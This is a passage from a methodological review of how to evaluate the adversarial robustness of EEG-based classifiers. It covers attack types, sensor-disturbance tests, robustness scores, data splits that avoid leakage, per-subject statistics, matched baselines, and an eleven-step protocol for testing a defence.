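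Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbing BEAMs*, describe SAGA, an earlier sparse attack on EEG by Feng and colleagues that uses adaptive masks to select time steps and electrodes automatically. Their own attacks target networks that diagnose epilepsy from maps of EEG power across the scalp. The dense attack uses FGSM to change every value in the maps, while the sparse attack uses an evolutionary search to select a few values to change. Both then convert the changes back into an EEG signal.

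Under the same distortion limit, the best success rate was 0.59 for the dense attack and 0.8 for the sparse one. If the limit really is the same, a dense attack can also use any sparse perturbation. The gap therefore suggests that the dense attack's single FGSM step was a weak search, and it does not show that sparse perturbations are inherently more dangerous.

The attacks had a success rate of at most 0.01 on networks that read the EEG directly. A simple modification to the attacks raised the rate to 0.64 with no extra distortion and no change to the victim models. These undefended models had looked almost perfectly robust because the original attacks were built for a different processing stage.

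### Physical limits

Physically constrained attacks, such as those of Wang and co-authors in 2022, limit the perturbation to signals that could plausibly arise in the real system. Consider a single electrical source near the scalp. It reaches every electrode with the same waveform but different strength, so the perturbation has the form

$$\delta=a\,s^{\top},$$

where $s$ is the waveform and $a$ holds one strength per electrode. If the position of the source fixes $a$, the attacker chooses 1,000 numbers for a four-second trial instead of 22,000.

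Liu and colleagues tested an extreme case in which every channel receives the same waveform. On motor imagery, EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell to 37%, compared with 25% without this restriction. ShallowCNN fell to 25% under the unrestricted universal perturbation but stayed at its clean accuracy of 74% under the restricted one, possibly because its spatial filters cancel signals that all channels share. Someone who ran only the restricted test would have concluded that this undefended network was fully robust.

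### Tests with sensor disturbances

Noise, loose electrodes and changes in amplitude can cause errors without an attacker. Bindra applied such disturbances to the certificate audit's EEGNet models, which had a clean accuracy of 59.4%. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the share of trials on which the predicted label changed.

| Disturbance | Accuracy lost | Labels changed |
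|---|---|---|
| Noise in the high-beta band, severity 0.5 | 31.9 | 72% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 0.5 | 30.9 | 69% |
| Amplitude halved | 29.6 | 64% |
| Half the channels lost | 28.7 | 65% |
| A tenth of the channels lost | 15.6 | 42% |
| Shift by 32 time samples | 1.7 | 12% |

PGD at ε = 0.25 lowered the same networks' accuracy by 25.7 points, less than any of the first four disturbances did. But the perturbations differed in size. If severity is the standard deviation of the noise and PGD's ε is a Euclidean norm, as it appears to be, Gaussian noise at severity 0.5 was about 300 times as large as the PGD perturbation for a trial with 22,000 entries. At larger ε, PGD also pushed accuracy far below chance, which random disturbances rarely do.

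The time shift shows why the last column is useful. It changed one label in eight but hardly moved accuracy, because some trials went from wrong to right and offset most of the new errors.

Bindra applied every disturbance after standardising each trial, but notes that real noise enters before that step. This matters most for the amplitude test. If a real amplifier halved its output, standardisation would restore the original scale and the classifier would receive the same signal as before. The 29.6-point loss therefore shows that the network is sensitive to the scale of its input, not that users of this system would experience such a fault.

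The channel-loss results can be checked against Wang and Li's *What Robustness Evaluation Is Needed Toward Practical Usage of EEG Decoding Models?*, which used the same motor-imagery dataset but pooled the trials of all nine people. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 42.1% with a tenth of the channels removed and to 29.5% with half removed. These losses of 17.0 and 29.6 points are close to Bindra's, despite the different training.

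Wang and Li also shuffled the order of the channels, which reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 27.7%. They conclude that models are considerably more sensitive to channel order than to missing channels, and describe performance with half the channels missing as reasonable. But EEGNet's accuracy in that case, 29.5%, is also close to the 25% expected from guessing. The effect of shuffling differs more clearly from that of losing a tenth of the channels, after which the network still works to some extent.

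Disturbance tests cover failures that a small ε excludes. A loose electrode changes the values on its channel by about as much as the signal itself, far beyond a limit of 0.05 standard deviations. A network could have perfect robust accuracy within that limit and still fail whenever an electrode came loose.

Random disturbances cannot replace worst-case tests, because a random draw is unlikely to find the harmful directions that a gradient attack follows. Bindra likewise presents the disturbances as a supplement to PGD.

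Some disturbances allow an exact worst-case test. With 22 channels, there are only 231 ways to lose two of them. An evaluator can try all 231 on each trial and count the trial as correct only if the label is right every time. This gives the exact robust accuracy for the loss of any two channels. The same method works for time shifts up to a fixed limit.

### What an expert would notice

Authors often justify a perturbation budget by saying that nobody would notice the change. Liu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues all base this claim on plots of EEG trials, spectra and scalp maps before and after the attack, in which the differences are hard to see. Such plots are weaker evidence than a test of whether trained readers can find the differences.

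Such a test could show an expert two versions of the same trial and ask which one was altered. An expert who cannot tell would be right half the time. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a score of 52% would be consistent with guessing. The display should use the scale and filters that experts normally work with. In some pairs, the altered version should contain random noise of the same size as the attack, to separate noticing a change from recognising an attack.

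The visibility of a perturbation matters more in some uses than in others. A doctor may inspect an ECG before acting on a diagnosis, although *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* notes that noise affects both manual and automated detection of abnormalities. With an EEG speller, the user would probably notice the wrong letters before anyone looked at the signal, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a severely paralysed patient may have no way to report the problem except through the speller.

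### Norm bounds or realistic constraints?

Norm bounds are useful because they make defences easier to compare. A limit on the maximum change is easy to state and check, and it does not depend on anyone's judgement of what looks natural. If two defences are tested at the same ε, in the same units and at the same stage, the same perturbations are allowed for both. But these include signals that no heart, brain or sensor would produce, such as Han and colleagues' square waves, so a developer might give up clean accuracy to resist changes that could never occur.

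Realistic constraints avoid that waste, but they make the attacker's task easier to get wrong and the defender's easier to pass. If $\mathcal P$ is a set of realistic perturbations that all lie within the norm bound, then

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\mathcal P}\ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon),$$

because the classifier has fewer perturbations to withstand. The gap may reflect real protection, or only a constraint that happens to exclude the perturbations to which the model is weak. ShallowCNN's 74% under a waveform common to all channels is an example of the second case, since a real source would reach the electrodes with different strengths and might avoid the cancellation.

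The type and size of the perturbations should depend on the claim being tested. To show that a training method makes EEG networks more robust, researchers need to use a norm-bounded attack so that others can compare the result. For a claim about a particular device, they need constraints that match how signals enter that device, and they need to compute the attack through all the device's later processing. They should also justify each constraint separately and show how accuracy changes when they remove it.

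An error caused by a realistic perturbation can also count in the norm-bounded test. The evaluator measures the perturbation's maximum norm at the stage where ε applies. If that norm is no larger than ε, the trial counts as broken, even if PGD failed on it.

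## Comparing robustness scores fairly across subjects and models

An evaluator can attack two defences at the same ε and still rank them wrongly, because the ranking also depends on which score they calculate, whose recordings went into training and testing, and how else the two models differ.

### Four scores and two models

Take one subject with $N$ test trials. Let $c_i=1$ if the classifier labels trial $i$ correctly without an attack, and $a_i=1$ if it also labels the trial correctly under every attack in the test. Otherwise they are 0. Then

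$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}=\frac1N\sum_i c_i,\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{adv}}=\frac1N\sum_i a_i,\qquad \mathrm{Drop}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{adv}},$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\sum_i c_i(1-a_i)}{\sum_i c_i},\qquad \mathrm{BAcc}_{\text{adv}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}a_i .$$

ASR is the attack success rate. BAcc is balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies over the $K$ classes, with $N_k$ trials in class $k$. Because $a_i$ cannot exceed $c_i$ here, ASR equals the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

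Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy from 80% to 40% and model B's from 55% to 38%.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 40% | 38% | A |
| Accuracy drop | 40 points | 17 points | B |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 31% | B |
| Errors under attack, as a share of all trials | 60% | 62% | A |

Some papers, including Wang and colleagues' image benchmark, also call the score in the last row the attack success rate. Carlini and colleagues note another variant, which counts any change of label, even when the original label was wrong. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives its formula.

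Model B's accuracy drop looks good partly because its clean accuracy was lower, and no model can lose more than its clean accuracy. A four-class model that always predicts the same class has 25% accuracy on balanced data with or without an attack, so its drop and its attack success rate are both zero. The pruned EEGNet that Rehman and Shafique tested was close to this case.

The comparison also involves different trials. Suppose A correctly labels all the trials that B does, plus another 25% of the test set. These extra trials may be hard ones near the decision boundary. If the attack makes A misclassify all of them, A gets 40 of the 55 shared trials per hundred right, compared with B's 38, so A is slightly more robust on the same trials. If the attack changes none of them, A gets only 15 of the 55 right. The averages are the same in both cases, so trial-by-trial results are needed to distinguish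 them.

For someone using the device, accuracy with and without an attack matters most, so these two scores belong in the main results. The drop in accuracy and the attack success rate help to explain them.

### When nine windows in ten belong to one class

The CHB-MIT seizure data, as processed by Cong and colleagues, contain 27,150 windows without a seizure and 2,690 with one. A classifier that always predicted "no seizure" would have 91.0% accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy. On new people, the frozen LaBraM encoder with a linear head had a lower accuracy, 86.3%, and a balanced accuracy of 55.6%.

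Ordinary accuracy can also hide a successful attack. For example, a detector might correctly label 60 of 90 seizure windows and 860 of 910 others. If an attack then makes it miss every seizure, accuracy falls only from 92% to 86% and the attack success rate is 6.5%, but balanced accuracy falls from 80.6% to 47.3%.

An attack can even raise accuracy if the evaluator does not keep counting initially wrong predictions as errors. In Cong and colleagues' tests on new people, the task-agnostic attack raised the accuracy of a linear-probing CBraMod seizure detector from 66.1% to 69.2%. It also reversed 10.6% of the initially correct predictions, and balanced accuracy fell from 54.0% to 51.8%. This pattern would arise if the attack corrected many false alarms but made the detector miss some seizures it had previously caught.

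Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit a medical device. A missed seizure can do more harm than a false alarm, so authors should also report accuracy under attack for each class.

### Which recordings to train and test on

The way a study divides its recordings determines what its score means for a user:

| Split | Training data | Test data | Situation it represents |
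|---|---|---|---|
| Within-session | Part of one person's session | The rest of that session | A device calibrated shortly before use |
| Cross-session | One person's other sessions | A session left out | The same user on another day |
| Leave-one-subject-out | All people but one | The person left out | A new user without calibration |

*The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) uses within-session tests, in which each of five groups of trials serves once as the test set. It describes the resulting scores as an upper bound on performance in live use. A defence tested this way could score worse on another day, even against the same attack.

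#### How neighbouring windows leak information

*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that windows recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and background brain activity. If one window goes into training and its neighbour into testing, a network can match the two by these shared features without learning anything about the task. The guide recommends splitting the data by session, block or subject.

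In SEED, for example, each person watched 45 films over three sessions. Cutting the recordings into one-second windows gives about 226 windows per film, all with the same label. Randomly putting 10% of the windows into the test set leaves about 99% of test windows with at least one direct neighbour outside that set.

Cong and colleagues used a 90/10 split for their same-person tests on SEED but do not say whether they kept all the data from each film on one side of the split. The fine-tuned LaBraM reached 86.0% balanced accuracy in these tests and 55.4% on new people. Some of that gap is expected because the model had learned from the same person's recordings, but leakage could also contribute.

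Studies of clean accuracy show how large the effect can be:

- Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, describe many diagnostic studies that randomly assign segments, so the same people appear in both training and test sets.
- *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* compared six families of models on recordings from 121 children. Classical pipelines lost more than 24 points of accuracy when the split was by child instead of by segment. A compact convolutional network still reached 72.7% on new children.
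- In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), networks scored very high on validation samples from the people they had trained on, but only at chance on new people.

The third result also suggests that if a developer uses leaky validation data to choose the training ε or the stopping point, the choice may be useless for new people, even when the final test is clean. The validation set therefore needs to be split along the same boundaries as the test set. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared more than 100,000 trained models and likewise recommends splitting by subject, except where training on the same user is acceptable, as it is for many brain-computer interfaces.

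Leakage probably also inflates accuracy under attack. An adversarially trained network learns to keep its prediction unchanged for inputs within ε of each training window. If a test window is very similar to a training window, the network has already trained on nearly the same perturbations. This benefit may differ between defences, so leakage could change their ranking.

A split that looks correct can be wrong if it relies on file names to identify subjects. The dataset in *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* reuses subject numbers across its diagnostic folders, so the study had to identify each person by both number and diagnosis.

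#### Keeping the attacker's data apart

A transfer attack needs a third set of recordings to train the surrogate, unless the claim concerns an attacker who has the victim's training data. For any other attacker, reusing those data will make the surrogate resemble the victim more than a real attacker's would, and the test will overstate the threat.

The surrogate should never train on the test trials, because it could memorise their labels. Memorising them might strengthen the attack by revealing what distinguishes those particular trials. It might also weaken the attack, because the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes on trials that the surrogate labels with near certainty.

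Cong and colleagues kept the attacker's reference trials out of the victim's training and test sets. In same-person tests, however, a reference trial may still have been recorded next to the trial under attack, so it is safer to separate whole sessions or blocks. With nine people and a leave-one-subject-out test, an evaluator could train the victim on four people and the surrogate on another four, then attack the ninth. Every defence has to be tested with the same split, because training on four people instead of eight will probably lower clean accuracy.

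### Nine people are nine observations

Trials from one person resemble each other, so thousands of trials from nine people provide less information about future users than the same number of independent trials would. Bindra's EEGNet models averaged 59.4% clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points between people. Each person's test session has 288 trials, or 2,592 in total. The 95% confidence interval is about ±1.9 points if we treat these trials as independent, but ±12.9 points if we treat the nine people as the sample. The wider interval is the relevant one for predicting the average accuracy of other users.

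Evaluators should therefore calculate each score separately for each person and then average across people, as Cong and colleagues do. This also stops people with more trials from dominating the result.

Comparing two defences on the same people is more precise, because differences between people largely cancel out. For example, in Bindra's tests the loss of accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.25 had a standard deviation of only 5.8 points across the nine people. Bindra gives a bootstrap interval of 22.4 to 29.6 points for the average loss, calculated by repeatedly resampling the nine people with replacement. Bootstrap intervals of this kind are often too narrow for so few people, and a conventional *t* interval from the same figures is wider, at 21.2 to 30.2 points.

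#### The sign-flip test

Let $d_s$ be subject $s$'s accuracy under attack with the defence minus the same subject's accuracy with the baseline. If the defence made no difference, each $d_s$ would be as likely to be positive as negative. With nine people, there are $2^9=512$ possible combinations of signs. The one-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one. If the defence helped all nine people, only the observed combination qualifies, so

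$$p=\frac{1}{512}\approx0.00195 .$$

With nine people, the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/512 (about 0.0020) one-sided or 2/512 (about 0.0039) two-sided, however large the effect.

Bindra used this test to show that PGD lowers accuracy, which is unsurprising. It is more useful to test whether a defence improves accuracy under attack compared with a matched baseline.

The limit matters when a paper makes many comparisons. Three networks, three attacks and three values of ε give 27 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which guards against false positives by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons, turns 1/512 into 0.053. Even a defence that helped every person in every comparison would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Authors can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance. Bindra used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected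 share of false discoveries.

Testing on more datasets also helps. *MOABB* (2018), which describes a software package for comparing EEG classifiers, recommends a separate test within each dataset, followed by a combined p-value. Stouffer's method, which *Classification of BCI-EEG based on augmented covariance matrix* (2023) names as the package's way of combining them, converts each p-value to a standard normal score $z_j$. In its simplest form, the combined score for $m$ datasets is

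$$Z=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j .$$

Two independent datasets with p = 0.05 each give a combined p-value of 0.01.

Leave-one-subject-out results need some caution even when the analysis treats each person as one data point. With nine subjects, any two training sets share seven of their eight people, so the nine networks are not independent. The p-value from a test across subjects does not measure how much the result would change with different training subjects.

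#### Seeds and individual results

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Changing the seed shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but it adds no new people. Three seeds for each of nine people still give only nine independent observations, so evaluators should average over seeds within each person before running the statistical test. They can report the variation between seeds separately.

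Results for each person belong in the paper or its supplement. *MOABB* notes that for some people no classifier reliably does better than another. A defence cannot show much benefit for them, and their small drops in accuracy under attack make the average look better. Averages can also hide people at high risk, as they did in Tapal and Bagley's identification study.

### What has to match between defences

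Chen and colleagues' results for alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT) show how two changes can be mistaken for one. The table gives EEGNet's balanced accuracy in per cent on four-class motor imagery, averaged over three runs. Each network was trained on the first session and tested on the second.

| Euclidean alignment | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 60.8 | 0.9 |
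| No | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 56.0 | 21.0 |
| Yes | Ordinary | 69.8 | 18.5 |
| Yes | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 73.3 | 36.3 |
| Yes | PGD, ε = 0.05 | 67.5 | 53.0 |

The best aligned network beats the unaligned, adversarially trained one by 32 points under attack, but it was trained with an ε five times as large (0.05 versus 0.01). When both are trained at ε = 0.01, the difference is 15 points, and the larger training ε accounts for the other 17. Chen and colleagues did not train the unaligned network at ε = 0.05, so the two can't be compared at that value.

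Some of the 15 points may also come from a difference in the attack's effective budget, because the same ε allows different changes at the electrodes with and without alignment.

Comparisons of clean accuracy also need an aligned baseline. Alignment alone raised clean accuracy by nine points, and adversarial training at ε = 0.01 added another 3.5. Comparing ABAT, which combines the two, only with an unaligned network would show a 12.5-point gain but not how much came from each.

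The effect of alignment also varies between datasets. On six-class imagery, alignment raised the clean accuracy of an ordinary EEGNet from 29.5% to 32.7% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.01 from 16.6% to 9.2%. Every comparison therefore needs its own aligned baseline.

Other differences can distort a comparison in similar ways:

- **Training recipe and augmentation.** Longer training or extra copies of the data can help without any defence. PAT adds copies with rescaled amplitude, so its baseline needs them too.
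- **Calibration data.** Both models should receive the same number of labelled trials from the new user. Unlabelled trials count as well. Chen and colleagues' robustness tests aligned each test session using all its trials, including later ones that a live system would not yet have. They also simulated live use by updating the alignment matrix with each new trial, but only without attacks.
- **Model size.** On four-class imagery, EEGNet had its best clean accuracy with a training ε of 0.01, while the larger ShallowCNN and DeepCNN did best at 0.03. A single training ε for all networks could therefore favour one of them. A defence that adds parameters also needs a baseline of similar size.
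- **Tuning.** Each method should get the same number of trial settings and the same rule for choosing among them. Choosing by clean accuracy alone would often favour weak adversarial training. A better rule might be the highest validation accuracy under attack among settings that lose no more than two points of clean accuracy.
- **Attack effort.** Equal effort does not mean identical attacks, because each defence needs an attack suited to it. Authors can report the number of gradient computations per trial. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts needs 500, while averaging over 20 random draws at each step raises this to 10,000.

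All attacks should use the true labels, because an attack based on predicted labels can correct the model's mistakes.

A large study outside EEG suggests that these details matter. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as members of a social network. They used the same data splits for all models, tuned each attacked model on clean data, and repeated the tests over five splits with three runs each. The results depended strongly on how the attacked model was trained and which nodes were attacked.

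Many earlier studies chose too few well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. A similar bias can arise in EEG if evaluators attack only the people with the best clean accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues did with the flicker speller. Ngo and colleagues largely excluded attacks designed around a defence, so their procedure shows how to match conditions, but not how to find the strongest attack.

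### A protocol for testing one EEG defence

Existing standards cover parts of such a protocol. The MOABB software provides shared datasets, fixed ways of splitting them, scores for each person and statistical tests, but the procedures described here concern clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' checklist covers threat models and attacks but not EEG subjects or sessions. The EEG defence benchmarks by Meng and colleagues and by Chen, Jia and Wu offer published results for comparison. An evaluator can combine these as follows:

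1. **Write down the threat model before running any attack.** State what the attacker wants, knows and can change, including ε with its norm, units and processing stage, and whether the attacker controls one trial or a whole session. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim without such conditions cannot be tested properly. The conditions also bind critics, since a larger perturbation than the claim allows does not refute it.

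2. **Divide the recordings by person, session or block.** Assign separate parts to training, validation, the attacker and the final test, and save the list. This prevents leakage and lets others repeat the same split.

3. **Train matched baselines.** Include ordinary training, plain adversarial training and the defence with each component removed, all with the same data, alignment and tuning effort. Otherwise, nobody can tell which component produced the improvement.

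4. **Freeze every model and measure clean performance.** Report balanced accuracy for each person and accuracy for each class. Later attacks must target exactly these models, because perturbations computed for an earlier version may fail on the final one.

5. **Run two simple controls.** Random noise with the same ε shows whether the model is sensitive to any disturbance of that size. Shuffling the training labels should bring clean accuracy down to chance, as it did in Bindra's tests, where EEGNet fell to 21.8% with four classes. This can reveal errors in handling the data. It cannot reveal leakage between neighbouring windows, because their labels no longer match after shuffling.

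6. **Run standard white-box attacks with true labels.** Use PGD with several restarts and loss functions, followed by AutoAttack. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and increase ε until it reaches zero. These checks can expose an attack that is too weak to support any conclusion.

7. **Design an adaptive attack.** Include every alignment, cleaning, detection and random step, and first confirm that the attack works on an undefended model. An attacker who studies the defence can exploit weaknesses that a general attack misses.

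8. **Add transfer attacks.** Use both defended and undefended surrogates, and the public encoder if the model has one. They can expose errors that the white-box attacks missed.

9. **Score all the attacks together.** Calculate balanced accuracy for each person from the joint results, so that a trial broken by any attack counts as an error.

10. **Compare the defence with its baseline person by person.** Average over seeds first, then report the mean difference, a confidence interval and the sign-flip test for the main comparison chosen in advance. This keeps the thousands of trials from making the evidence look stronger than it is.

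11. **Publish the code, trained weights, splits and perturbed trials.** Include the model's scores for every trial, the number of gradient computations and the seeds. Others can then verify each error without rerunning the attack. Save the trials in the number format that the device uses and test them again after saving. Wang and colleagues give similar advice for images, because rounding can alter a perturbation. If an EEG system stores voltages in steps of 0.1 µV, for example, a change of 0.04 µV may disappear.
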